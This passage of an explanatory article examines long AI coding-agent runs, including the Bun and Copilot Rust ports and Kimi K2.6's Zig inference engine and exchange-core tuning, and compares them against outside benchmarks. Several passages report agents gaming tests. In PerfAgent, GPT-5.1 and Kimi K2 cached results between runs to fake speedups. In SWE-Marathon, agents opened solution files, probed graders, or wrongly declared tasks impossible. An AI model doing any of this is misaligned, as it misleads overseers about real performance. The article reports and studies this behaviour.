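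The old test suite made the port possible. Its tests are written in TypeScript and run Bun from the outside, so they worked on the Rust version without changes. On one version of Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests, which make almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port only after every test passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted.

Even this suite missed some bugs. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, which are things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one. The team has since fixed them all. One came from a placeholder value that an agent never replaced. It cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. Another came from a necessary step written inside a check. Zig runs the check in every version of the program, but Rust removes it, along with the step, from the version that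 users get.

Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) how the tests could be good enough for a million lines of unreviewed code when they had missed so many bugs in the Zig version. He has a point, because the tests can only show that the two versions agree on what they check, including any bugs that both share. But Sumner also relied on Rust's compiler, which rules out many memory errors, and on agents that reviewed every change. He read a lot of the code himself, though far from all of it.

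Public use provides further evidence, since Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has used the Rust version since June. Willison (2026) checked his own copy and found 563 Rust source file names in it, along with the number of an unreleased Bun version. At that scale, serious faults in common features would probably have become obvious quickly, though rare ones could remain.

### GitHub's gradual rewrite

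GitHub took a slower route in migrating the runtime behind Copilot, its AI programming assistant, from TypeScript to Rust. This runtime is itself a harness. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) reports that the new version has 800,000 lines.

*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the port took about three and a half months, cost around $120,000 in tokens and needed roughly three weeks of Toub's time. He estimates that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. GitHub promoted the port as the work of one engineer and a team of agents, but *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) notes that colleagues built the connections to other languages and reviewed the code, although no human read all 800,000 lines.

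Sumner had replaced everything at once to avoid temporary code that joined the two halves. Toub replaced one component at a time, and GitHub published 135 releases along the way. Downie (2026) adds in *Making the migration affordable* that the change took 128 pull requests and that the existing end-to-end tests, which check the whole product, ran against the new code throughout. If a test failed, the newest component was the most likely cause. Bun's agents had no working program to test until they had translated nearly all of it.

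These projects grew about eightfold in lines of code between February and September 2026. Token costs grew in proportion, at roughly 15 to 20 cents per line for the C compiler, Bun and the Copilot runtime. Line count is a crude measure, and the cost figures exclude salaries. Bun and the Copilot runtime already existed, so these larger projects were not simply harder versions of the C compiler.

Engineer's Codex argues that rewrites suit agents well because the old program serves as the specification, although agents tend to miss behaviour that nobody wrote down. Bun's regressions fit that description. A port can also be checked directly against the old program. In a smaller project from February, which Willison (2026) quotes, a developer of the Ladybird web browser ported 25,000 lines of its JavaScript engine to Rust in two weeks. The old and new versions had to produce byte-for-byte identical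 output.

Agents can also build large programs without an existing program to copy. OpenAI describes a product of about a million lines that began without any human-written code and was built by agents over five months, directed by three engineers. People had to decide what the product should do as well as whether it worked.

A SysY compiler has no old version to translate, but it is closer to a port in that an agent can use the language definition, public tests and gcc to determine the correct result.

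### The projects compared

| Project | Specification | Tests | Human role | Duration | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2.6's SysY compiler | SysY language; edition unknown | 140 functional tests; unclear whether hidden | None during the run, according to Moonshot; preparation unknown | 10 hours | One sentence in a press article |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro's SysY compiler | Peking University course project | 233 tests, hidden according to Xiaomi | Set the task; preparation unknown | 4.3 hours | Company announcement with scores by stage |
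| Anthropic's C compiler | C, with gcc compatibility | Public test suites, real programs and comparison with gcc | Carlini designed the harness and kept improving the tests | 2 weeks | Detailed post and source code |
| Grit | Behaviour of Git | Git's own suite of about 42,000 tests | Chacon steered the agents and merged their work | April to June 2026, with a long break | Detailed post and source code |
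| Ladybird's JavaScript engine | Existing engine | Existing tests and identical output | A developer chose each step and wrote hundreds of prompts | 2 weeks | Developer's account, quoted by Willison |
| Bun | Existing Zig program | Over 60,000 existing tests | Sumner planned the port, watched the agents and read part of the code | 11 days | Detailed post, list of regressions and public preview |
| GitHub's Copilot runtime | Existing TypeScript program | Existing end-to-end tests | Toub led the port; colleagues built connections and reviewed code | 14.5 weeks | Detailed post and product releases |

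## The runs that sped up a language model and a trading engine

K2.6's other two long runs consisted largely of making programs faster. Unlike an agent writing a compiler, an agent doing this work has no list of failing tests to work through. It has to find out what makes the program slow, and a change that looks promising may make things worse.

### Measure, change, check, measure again

To optimise a program, the agent usually repeats a cycle of measuring the program's speed, looking for the bottleneck (the part that most limits its speed), changing the code and checking that the output is still right.

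Moonshot published the speeds at the start and end of its runs but not the steps in between. *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces every round of a much smaller job, in which GPT-5.1 had to speed up a text-replacement function in NumPy, a numerical library for Python. The PerfAgent workflow gives an ordinary coding agent test results and reports from a profiler, a tool that records at regular intervals which function a program is executing.

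The agent's first two attempts added shortcuts for common cases, which made the function 1.40 and then 2.36 times as fast as the original. The profiler showed that the function still spent a lot of time creating a separate object for every piece of text. No shortcut could avoid that, so the agent wrote a dedicated routine in C, a faster language, and reached 5.56 times the original speed. The next profile showed a needless scan for the length of each string, and removing it raised the speedup to 5.87 times. A fifth attempt was slightly slower, at 5.85, so PerfAgent kept the fourth.

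A profile is useful because it shows how much a change could gain. If a function takes up a share f of the running time and the agent makes it s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Doubling the speed of a function that takes 40% of a program's running time makes the whole program 1.25 times as fast, while eliminating a function that takes 2% makes it only about 2% faster. Each change alters the share of time each function takes, so the agent needs to profile the program again.

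Deng and colleagues tested how much each kind of feedback matters, using GSO (102 tasks) and SWE-fficiency-Lite (100 tasks), both drawn from popular Python libraries. The table shows the share of tasks on which GPT-5.1 produced a correct program and achieved at least 95% of a human expert's speed-up, after the researchers removed results obtained by cheating.

| Setup | GSO | SWE-fficiency-Lite |
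|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, an ordinary coding agent | 19.6% | 26% |
| Up to five rounds with timing only | 29.4% | 46% |
| Timing and tests | 20.6% | 46% |
| Timing and profiler | 34.4% | 57% |
| PerfAgent: timing, tests and profiler | 39.2% | 74% |

Tests alone made more of the programs correct, but they helped the agent match the experts only when combined with the profiler. This is probably because the profiler led the agent to attempt bigger changes, which break things more often. Extra attempts do not explain the result either. Even with five OpenHands attempts per task, and the benchmark's hidden results used to pick the best one, the scores were only 26.5% and 68%, at more than twice PerfAgent's cost.

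PerfAgent helped Moonshot's older models less. With two versions of Kimi K2 from 2025, it raised the score from 3.9% to 5.9% on GSO and from 22% to 32% on SWE-fficiency-Lite. Deng and colleagues found that open models generally struggled to pick out what mattered in a profile and act on it. If Moonshot's account of the exchange-core run is accurate, K2.6 is much better at this than K2 was.

### From 15 to 193 tokens per second

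In the Zig run, K2.6 downloaded Qwen3.5-0.8B to a Mac and wrote an inference engine for it, the software that loads a model's weights and uses them to generate text. Over 14 iterations, K2.6 raised the engine's speed from about 15 to about 193 tokens per second. This made it nearly 13 times as fast, an average gain of 20% per iteration.

Moonshot AI also reports that the finished engine was about 20% faster than LM Studio, a popular application for running language models on personal computers. That implies LM Studio generated about 161 tokens per second. How good these speeds are depends on the Mac and on how the engine stored the weights, because memory usually limits the speed of text generation.

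The engine uses nearly all of the model's 0.8 billion weights to produce each token. Each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a token needs roughly 1.6 billion operations. At 193 tokens per second, that comes to 0.3 trillion operations per second, while the graphics processor of a recent Mac can perform several trillion. But the weights do not fit into the small, fast memory inside the processor, so it has to fetch them from main memory for every token and spends much of its time waiting for them. The rate at which memory can deliver data is called memory bandwidth.

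Measurements by researchers at Apple support this. They ran six language models on two laptops, one with an M4 chip and one with the newer M5, which has 28% more memory bandwidth and much faster hardware for multiplying tables of numbers. The M5 generated text only 19–27% faster, in line with its bandwidth, but it was 3.3 to 4.1 times as fast at reading the prompt and producing the first token. Calculation speed limits this stage because the processor handles all the prompt's tokens together and uses each weight it fetches for many of them.

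The bandwidth that an engine needs is therefore roughly

tokens per second × number of weights × bytes per weight

Engines often store weights with fewer bits than the original model uses, which is called quantisation. It saves memory and time but makes the model slightly less accurate. For 193 tokens per second, the engine would need:

- 16 bits per weight: 193 × 0.8 billion × 2 bytes ≈ 309 GB/s
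- 8 bits per weight: 193 × 0.8 billion × 1 byte ≈ 154 GB/s
- 4 bits per weight: 193 × 0.8 billion × 0.5 bytes ≈ 77 GB/s

Rearranging the formula gives the theoretical maximum speed on each Mac, in tokens per second. Real engines run slower than this.

| Chip | Memory bandwidth | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 | 120 GB/s | 75 | 150 | 300 |
| M5 | 153 GB/s | 96 | 191 | 383 |
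| M4 Pro | 273 GB/s | 171 | 341 | 683 |
| M4 Max | up to 546 GB/s | 341 | 683 | 1,365 |

Moonshot's post gives neither the Mac model nor the precision of the weights. On a basic M4, K2.6's engine could reach 193 tokens per second only with weights compressed to 4 bits, and it would then use a respectable 64% of the available bandwidth. On an M4 Pro with the same weights, it would use just 28%, leaving plenty of room for improvement. Of the chips in this table, only the M4 Max could reach that speed with uncompressed 16-bit weights.

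Other people have run the same model faster. The *Qwen3.5-0.8B* page for oMLX, an inference program, lists a user's benchmark result of 303.8 tokens per second on an M4 Pro. At 16 bits, that speed would take 486 GB/s of memory bandwidth, far more than the chip has, so the user almost certainly ran a compressed version. The 193 tokens per second from K2.6's engine isn't remarkable in itself, but that doesn't make the engine bad, since it may have run on a slower Mac.

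The comparison with LM Studio would be more informative if the conditions were the same. *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs*, a DeepLearning.AI article, states that both programs ran on the same hardware, which Moonshot's post only implies. The precision of the weights matters just as much. If K2.6's engine used 4-bit weights and LM Studio used 8-bit ones, K2.6's engine would be twice as fast at equal efficiency, so a lead of 20% would mean it was less efficient.

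Longer conversations also run more slowly, because the engine has to read stored data about the earlier tokens as well as the weights. In the oMLX result, increasing the context from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens cut the speed by 8%. Running four conversations at once doubled the total to 610.9 tokens per second, since each weight fetched from memory was used for all four. Moonshot's figure is probably for a single conversation, but Moonshot does not specify this in the post.

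A 20% lead over LM Studio would be plausible even under identical conditions. Each token takes 6.2 milliseconds at 161 tokens per second and 5.2 at 193, so K2.6's engine had to save one millisecond per token. If the engine sent the graphics processor 300 separate tasks for every token, saving three microseconds on each would account for almost the whole difference. An engine built for a single model can merge tasks and leave out general-purpose code that LM Studio needs to run many models.

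Specialised engines written by human developers show gains of similar size. Basecompute's *BaseRT* describes an engine written directly for Metal, Apple's interface for programming graphics processors. It reports generating text up to 1.35 times as fast as MLX, Apple's own framework, and up to 1.56 times as fast as llama.cpp, a widely used open-source engine. LM Studio uses these two engines to run models on a Mac. Writing an engine in Zig doesn't guarantee such an advantage. *ziggy-llm*, another engine in Zig, generates about 49 tokens per second with the larger Qwen3.5 2B, while llama.cpp generates 62 on the same laptop.

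An engine that skipped a few of the model's layers would also be faster, and its output might still look fluent. The usual check is to run the same prompts through the new engine and an established one, with both always choosing the most likely next token, and compare the results. Small rounding differences are normal, so a stricter test compares the probabilities the two engines assign to each possible token. Moonshot reports no such test, though K2.6 may well have run one.

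Moonshot also does not appear to have published the code. A Hugging Face user asked whether the company would release it or at least write a technical post about it, but Moonshot has not replied in that discussion.

Little is known about the human role. Xinyu Zhou of Moonshot reportedly said that someone without prior experience in Zig or Metal made the example on a laptop. If so, that person could choose the task and judge the speed, but could hardly have guided the agent through the details of the code. This makes the agent's independence more credible, but it also means that perhaps no one with the relevant expertise reviewed the result. A 20% difference is also hard to measure reliably on a laptop, because it slows down when it gets hot and other programs compete for its memory. Alternating several runs of both engines would reduce this problem.

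### How unfamiliar Zig is

Moonshot presents the Zig run as proof of "exceptional out-of-distribution generalization", meaning that the model succeeded at something unlike its training examples. This argument depends on Zig being rare. *Zig creator seeks 'uncompromising perfection' before blessing 1.0* (Anderson, 2026) also calls Zig a niche language, ranked 82nd, and describes it as an attempt to match the speed of C with fewer pitfalls for programmers.

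Zig is rarely used, but K2.6 was probably familiar with it. Bun alone contained more than half a million lines of public Zig before its port to Rust, and K2.6's training data very likely included some of them. Zig also has the variables, functions and loops that programmers know from C, and its compiler reports many mistakes. If the engine used the graphics processor, the code that mattered most for speed was probably not in Zig, because programs for Apple's graphics processors normally use Metal's language, which derives from C++.

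K2.6 could download a model during the run, so it had at least some internet access and may have been able to look up documentation or other engines' code. DeepLearning.AI's article describes K2.6 as porting existing inference code to Zig. If so, it had a working program to follow, and the difficult part was making the port fast.

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) reports a harder test of unfamiliar languages, in which six agents attempted simple tasks, such as sorting numbers, in four languages invented as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has only eight symbols, which move a pointer along a row of memory cells and change their contents. Befunge-98 programs run in all directions across a two-dimensional grid. Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs look like plays.

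Each agent faced 80 problems per language. It could run its programs any number of times and had three chances per problem to pass six hidden tests. Models solve nearly all of these problems in Python, so the difficulty comes from the languages. The table shows the percentage of problems each agent solved, next to its score on SWE-bench Verified.

| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean of the four languages |
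|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (highest reasoning setting) | 78.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0 | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

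Kimi K2.5 came last by a wide margin, although it was less than three points behind the best agent on SWE-bench Verified. However, the study's list of settings identifies the Kimi model as "kimi-k2-thinking", so the agent labelled K2.5 may have been the older K2 Thinking.

The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate their Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code instead of writing it by hand. The study calls this metaprogramming. On one Brainfuck problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-byte program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose output was 13 times as long and passed every test. When Sharma and colleagues banned generators, the number of Brainfuck problems solved fell from 64 to 27 for Opus 4.6 and from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4.

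Describing the trick to weaker agents barely helped, but giving them a library of working helper code made a large difference. With the library, Sonnet 4.6 solved 64 problems in Brainfuck, up from 12. This suggests it matters a great deal whether K2.6 had existing code to build on in the Zig run.

The study also tested whether agents do better when they can run their programs more often. Opus 4.6 did, but Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom even with unlimited attempts. A budget of 4,000 tool calls would therefore not have been enough by itself to get from 15 to 193 tokens per second, and K2.6 had to learn something from the results.

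None of this refutes Moonshot's account, because the study did not test K2.6 and used languages far stranger than Zig. Still, an earlier Kimi model did poorly in the study, which is a reason not to read too much into one success. The Zig run shows that K2.6 can do demanding work in a less common relative of C, but not much about how it would handle a language it had hardly seen.

### How exchange-core handles an order

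In the 13-hour run, K2.6 worked on existing code. Exchange-core, a Java program, splits its work between matching engines and risk engines.

A matching engine keeps an order book, the list of open offers to buy or sell something. Suppose one trader offers to sell 5 shares at $101 and another offers 10 at $102. A third trader then orders 8 shares at no more than $102 each. The matching engine takes the cheapest offer first, so the buyer gets 5 shares at $101 and 3 at $102, and an offer of 7 shares at $102 remains in the book.

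A risk engine makes sure traders can pay. Before matching, it sets aside the most the order could cost, which is 8 × $102 = $816. The actual price is $811, so the engine returns $5 to the buyer and credits the sellers. It must do this without letting a trader spend the same money twice.

The *exchange-core* README describes a pipeline in which each processor core handles one stage of the work, one share of the user accounts or one share of the order books. An exchange can therefore run several matching engines, each responsible for different order books, and several risk engines, each responsible for different accounts. Each engine runs in its own thread, a sequence of instructions that can occupy a processor core.

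Moonshot reports that K2.6 changed the arrangement "from 4ME+2RE to 2ME+1RE", evidently meaning from four matching engines and two risk engines to two matching engines and one risk engine.

### Why fewer threads can be faster

Halving the number of workers can get more done because threads that work on a common stream of orders have to coordinate. In this design, all the matching engines read from one shared queue, and each has to check every order, even those that belong to another engine. Whenever one core changes data that another core needs, the processor has to move the new version between them, which can take longer than matching a simple order.

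A simple model shows the effect. Let w be the time that matching takes per order with a single thread, and let every thread add a coordination cost k. With n threads, the time per order is

w/n + kn

With invented values of 400 nanoseconds for w and 100 for k, one thread takes 500 nanoseconds per order, two take 400, and four take 500. Four threads could be fastest if coordination took less time or each order required more work.

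The number of cores also matters. In engines built for speed, a waiting thread often keeps checking for new orders instead of going to sleep, so it uses a whole core even when it has nothing to do. Six such threads on a machine with four free cores would keep interrupting one another, while three could each have their own core.

Designers of real exchanges have drawn similar conclusions. Slides about the trading company LMAX, from the software conference QCon London, recommend running the matching engine on a single thread to remove contention, which occurs when threads compete for the same resource. Exchange-core uses LMAX's Disruptor, a library for passing data between threads.

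According to Moonshot, K2.6 found the bottlenecks with flame graphs, which show each function in a profile as a bar, with the functions it called stacked on top. A wider bar means that more of the measured time went into that function. An allocation flame graph shows memory instead of time. Java programs have to clean up discarded data regularly, which can interrupt their work, so a function that creates many short-lived objects may slow down the whole engine. A CPU flame graph could also have revealed idle threads, because the loop where they wait for orders would appear as a wide bar.

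It is less clear whether the agent made these graphs on its own initiative. In the PerfAgent experiments, Deng and colleagues also tried explaining in the prompt how to use a profiler and leaving the rest to the agent. GPT-5.1 then matched the experts on only 16.7% of the GSO tasks, compared with 39.2% when the workflow ran the profiler and summarised the results. If Moonshot's engineers set up similar reports for K2.6, that would have helped it substantially.

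Moonshot does not say how much each change contributed to the gains either. The thread arrangement may have contributed most of them or very little, since the agent also modified more than 4,000 lines and tried 12 strategies. The number of engines is probably just a setting. An experienced engineer would try several values early on, and a script could test them all in minutes.

### Whether the engine was near its limits

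Moonshot gives results for two workloads without describing either. "Medium" throughput rose about 2.9-fold, from 0.43 to 1.24 million transactions per second, and "performance" throughput rose about 2.3-fold, from 1.23 to 2.86 million. Moonshot states the gains as 185% and 133%. The second matches the published speeds, but the first works out to 188%. Rounding can explain the difference, because a starting speed of 0.435 million would give 185%.

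According to Moonshot, K2.6 achieved this "despite the engine already operating near its performance limits". Exchange-core's own benchmarks make that hard to believe. The project's website, *exchange-core*, reports 5 million operations per second with a single order book on an Intel Xeon X5690, which it describes as a ten-year-old processor. Moonshot's starting speeds were 9% and 25% of that figure, and K2.6's best result was 57%.

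The comparison is not entirely fair, because the project's benchmark is easy. It has one order book, 1,000 users and about 1,000 open orders, so most of the data fits into the processor's fast memory. Traders only move an existing order to another price in 82% of the messages, and only about 6% of messages lead to a trade. Moonshot's medium workload may involve many order books and far more users, which would make the engine wait for main memory much more often.

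But the project also has a target for large exchanges. With 3 million users and 100,000 order books, the engine should handle more than 1 million operations per second, with even the slowest taking less than a millisecond. On Moonshot's medium workload, the original version reached less than half that rate, and K2.6's version exceeded it. One possible explanation is that K2.6 corrected a starting configuration that did not suit Moonshot's machine. That would be useful work, but different from speeding up a program that experts had already tuned to its limit.

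### Correctness, latency and other machines

Latency, the time that a single order takes, is often more important to traders than throughput, and according to the README, the project's priority is the average latency of moving an order. Raising throughput can increase latency. For example, an engine might collect orders in groups of 1,000 because it can process a group more efficiently. At a million orders per second, a group takes a millisecond to fill, so the first order in it waits about 2,000 times as long as the half microsecond that a typical order takes in the project's benchmark.

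The project's measurements show how quickly latency can deteriorate near full load:

| Operations per second | Typical (median) latency | Slowest 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.5 µs | 31 µs |
| 5 million | 1.5 µs | 170 µs |
| 6 million | 5 µs | 520 µs |
| 7 million | 60 µs | 1,900 µs |

Moonshot reports no latency for either version. K2.6's changes may have lowered it, since fewer threads mean fewer handovers between cores, but they could also have raised it.

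Moonshot AI does not mention any correctness tests for exchange-core either. They would matter a great deal after changes to 4,000 lines of multithreaded code, where mistakes often depend on timing. If two threads update a balance in the wrong order once in a hundred million transactions, a short benchmark will probably miss the error.

Exchange-core is fairly easy to check thoroughly. Its matching and risk operations are deterministic, so the same sequence of orders should always produce the same trades. A tester could record a few hundred million orders, run them through the old and new versions, and compare every trade and balance. The engine can also report the total amount of each currency in the system, which must not change because trading only moves money between accounts and fees. The project also has tests for consistency, latency and sudden delays, and anyone could run them on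 the modified code if Moonshot published it.

PerfAgent's results show why such checks are necessary. In one experiment with GPT-5.1 on SWE-fficiency-Lite, the agent received only timing feedback and appeared to match the experts on 62% of the tasks. The researchers' detector flagged 18 of these results as cheating. In 14 of them, the program stored information from one run and reused it in the next, so it looked much faster without doing the work any faster. When the researchers changed the feedback to time only the first run, such cases dropped to three.

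Moonshot's older models did this too. With PerfAgent, Kimi K2 seemed to match the experts on 46% of the SWE-fficiency-Lite tasks and 10.8% of the GSO tasks. Without the cheating, the figures were 32% and 5.9%. There is no evidence that K2.6 cheated in either of its long runs. But a trading benchmark that repeats the same orders, or a text-generation benchmark that repeats the same prompt, would make the same kind of cheating possible, and no one could detect it from the published speeds.

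The best number of threads also depends on the machine. Two matching engines may be ideal on Moonshot's hardware but too few on a server with 64 cores and thousands of busy order books. Testing the old code with 2ME+1RE, and the new code with 4ME+2RE, on several machines would show how much of the gain came from the thread setting and how much from the 4,000 changed lines.

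## How Kimi K2.6 did in outside tests, and what its successors added

Moonshot's three coding runs all ended well, but the company has not said how many similar attempts failed. Outside tests give a better idea of how often K2.6 succeeds. They suggest it was a strong model for short programming jobs in April 2026 but usually failed at very long ones.

### Run length, human time and success rate

The length of a run is a poor guide to the difficulty of the work, partly because it depends on how fast the servers generate text. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* and found that a step took 23 seconds with the fastest model and 141 seconds with the slowest. At those speeds, a 13-hour run fits about 2,000 steps with the fastest model but only about 330 with the slowest.

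The time a person would need for a task is a better measure of its difficulty than the length of the model's run, so a two-hour run can be a greater achievement than an overnight one. *Kimi K3* reports that Moonshot's later model K3 reproduced a set of astrophysics results in about two hours. Moonshot estimates that an experienced researcher would have needed one or two weeks.

Neither figure shows how often an agent succeeds. Claw Eval, a test of agents on everyday digital work, helps here because it repeats each task. Moonshot AI reports that K2.6 completed 80.9% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 62.3% in all three. The outcome therefore varied between attempts for almost one task in five. A company can publish the best of three runs, so a published success doesn't show that a customer's single run will work.

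METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates their 50% time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has an even chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the estimation method.

METR first pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. The agent then attempts each of more than 100 tasks six times. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, this is a logistic regression on the logarithm of the time, which we can write as

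p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time for a task, p is the agent's chance of completing it, h is the 50% time horizon, and b determines how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket equals 2 and the chance is 50%.

If a model has a time horizon of two hours and b is 1, it has an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person 30 minutes, but a 99% chance only on tasks that take a person about 73 seconds. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one accurately would require many very short tasks.

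An even chance of success is also an average over tasks that differ a lot. GPT-5's time horizon is about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third and has mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps only with the mixed group.

METR has not listed an estimate for K2.6. In November 2025 it measured K2 Thinking, an older Kimi model that is probably weaker. The compiler job is also far too long for METR's method, because its current tasks don't give reliable estimates above 16 hours. Moonshot's figure of four engineers working for two months is 80 times that limit, and even the 60 class hours of Peking University's practice course exceed it.

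### Moonshot's own scores

The table compares K2.6 with its predecessor and rival models of the time, using percentages Moonshot AI published at launch. SWE-Bench Pro is a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified, and APEX-Agents covers professional work in areas such as law and banking.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
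| SWE-Bench Pro | 50.7 | 58.6 | 57.7 | 53.4 | 54.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.8 | 80.2 | Not given | 80.8 | 80.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 50.8 | 66.7 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 68.5 |
| Toolathlon | 27.8 | 50.0 | 54.6 | 47.2 | 48.8 |
| APEX-Agents | 11.5 | 27.9 | 33.3 | 33.0 | 32.0 |

Moonshot let K2.6 reason before acting, gave it the full context window and averaged the coding scores over ten runs. Moonshot ran Terminal-Bench with the standard Terminus-2 harness and the SWE-bench tests with an in-house harness adapted from the open-source SWE-agent. K2.6 beat K2.5 by 15.9 points on Terminal-Bench but by only 3.4 on SWE-bench Verified, where K2.5 already did well.

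In a study of compaction, Nguyen and colleagues measured 59.2% for K2.6 on Terminal-Bench, 7.5 points below Moonshot's figure, although they used the same harness. The difference could come from the "preserve thinking" mode, the servers that ran the model or the time limits. Moonshot recommends its own service for reproducing its scores, because some other providers run the model less accurately.

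These tests are also much shorter than the runs in Moonshot's showcase. Most attempts at a Terminal-Bench task end within 20 minutes, so a score of 66.7% doesn't help much in predicting how K2.6 would perform over ten hours.

### No solved tasks out of 46

K2.6 did badly on a benchmark designed for longer work. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 tasks, each with a 90-minute limit. The tasks include software engineering, scientific computing, games and repairing faulty data-analysis programs. Nearly all the models, including K2.6, used Terminus-2.

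The benchmark awards partial credit. A grading program checks several subtasks and gives each a score r between 0 and 1. The score for the whole task is

R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where the weights w are usually equal. An agent that finishes two of four equal subtasks, gets 0.8 on the third and fails the fourth scores 0.7. Li and colleagues count a task as solved if the score is at least 0.95.

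K2.6 solved none of the tasks. Grok 4.20 was the only other model that solved none, while the best, Grok 4.5, solved 13. K2.6 came close on five tasks, with a best score of 0.94. With partial credit, it averaged 0.25, compared with 0.10 for Grok 4.20.

The time limit probably explains some of this. K2.6's attempts lasted 92.5 minutes on average, slightly more than the limit, so most of them must have run out of time. The exchange-core run lasted almost nine times as long. A model can fail this benchmark and still finish similar work if left to run overnight.

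But K2.6 also tended to stop with most of the work still to do, which more time would not have fixed. When it stopped before the limit, its average score was only 0.11, compared with 0.22 to 0.51 for the other models that Li and colleagues mention. A harness can partly compensate by checking the result and telling the model to continue. Without such a check, an agent given a ten-hour job overnight might stop after 20 minutes.

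The second version of the benchmark, from October 2026, has 77 tasks and a three-hour limit. Li and colleagues also corrected faults in some of the original tasks and in the grading system, so the exact scores from the first version should be treated with some caution. In the new tests, 42% of successes came after the first hour, and Hunyuan hy4 would have ranked ninth instead of fourth if the tests had ended after an hour. K2.6 was tested again, and several later open-weight models did better.

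### Tests closer to Moonshot's runs

The tasks in *SWE-Marathon* are much closer in size to the compiler job. They have time limits of two to ten hours, and *SWE-Marathon* estimates that an expert would need 40 to 400 hours for each. Besides the C compiler, the 20 tasks include rewriting part of the server-management system Kubernetes in Rust and building working copies of Slack and Excel.

K2.6 attempted every SWE-Marathon task five times in each of two harnesses, Terminus-2 and Moonshot's own Kimi Code. None of the 13 combinations of model and harness succeeded in more than 30% of attempts, so K2.6 failed at least 70% of the time in both harnesses, including the one Moonshot recommends. This is the best available evidence against treating the three showcase runs as typical. But the benchmark's standards are strict. A compiler fails if it misses one of about 900 tests, and a working product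 fails if its user interface has a serious fault.

The most common problems across all the models were checking their own work poorly, declaring a task impossible, and stopping too early. In 13.8% of attempts, an agent took at least one step towards cheating, such as opening a file with the solution or looking for weaknesses in the grading program.

Extra steps also bring diminishing returns. *DeskCraft* (2026), a benchmark of work in desktop applications, allowed K2.6 up to 300 actions per task. The model had completed 17.0% of the tasks after 25 actions and 34.3% after 100. It completed only 13 more tasks after that, and none beyond action 200. More steps usually won't help an agent that has misunderstood its task, but a long run can still be worthwhile for speeding up a program, because every small gain counts.

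### Thirty hours with nothing to do

Five K2.6 agents each ran for 30 hours, more than twice as long as any of the three coding runs, in an experiment that gave them no task. For *Is this machine playing?* (2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues put AI coding assistants in control of a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents received text descriptions of the island and could walk, jump, and carry or throw objects. Their instructions described them as curious and easily bored but gave them no goal.

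A controlling program kept each agent running for 30 hours. It started each session with the word "Begin" and prompted the agent to continue whenever it stopped. Every hour, the program cleared the context window and reset the island but kept the agent's files, so each agent worked through 30 one-hour sessions connected by its notes. Almost any model can run for days with a program like this, so duration alone is not much of an achievement.

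Cloos and colleagues compared K2.6 with other models by the number of different activities their agents took up, which measures variety, not success. Their detailed findings come from 13 agents that used Claude Opus 4.7. They built towers, drew patterns with cubes and invented versions of bowling and basketball. Sometimes they did nothing and replied with only a full stop when prompted to continue.

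The findings about the agents' notes matter more for coding. After 30 hours, Cloos and colleagues gave the agents four measurable goals, such as building the tallest possible tower in a fixed time. The experienced agents generally did better than new ones. When the researchers deleted a note about a technique, the agent got worse at the goal that required it, but deleting a false note improved performance. One agent had recorded as fact that it could not put the rock down, and only later discovered that it could.

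A coding agent's notes carry the same risk. If another program slows the computer down during a speed test, the agent may record a good change as a bad one and never try it again. Notes about speed are safer if they include the test conditions, so that the agent can repeat the test.

### A service that passed its own tests

Kilo, a company that makes AI coding tools, examined the code behind one of K2.6's results in unusual detail. In *We Gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 the Same Workflow Orchestration*, Darko from Kilo describes giving both models the same 1,042-line specification for a service that coordinates multi-step jobs, such as collecting the day's payments, charging customers and sending receipts. Programs called workers carry out the steps. A worker claims a step for a limited time, called a lease. If the lease runs out, the service treats the worker as crashed and lets another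 one try the step.

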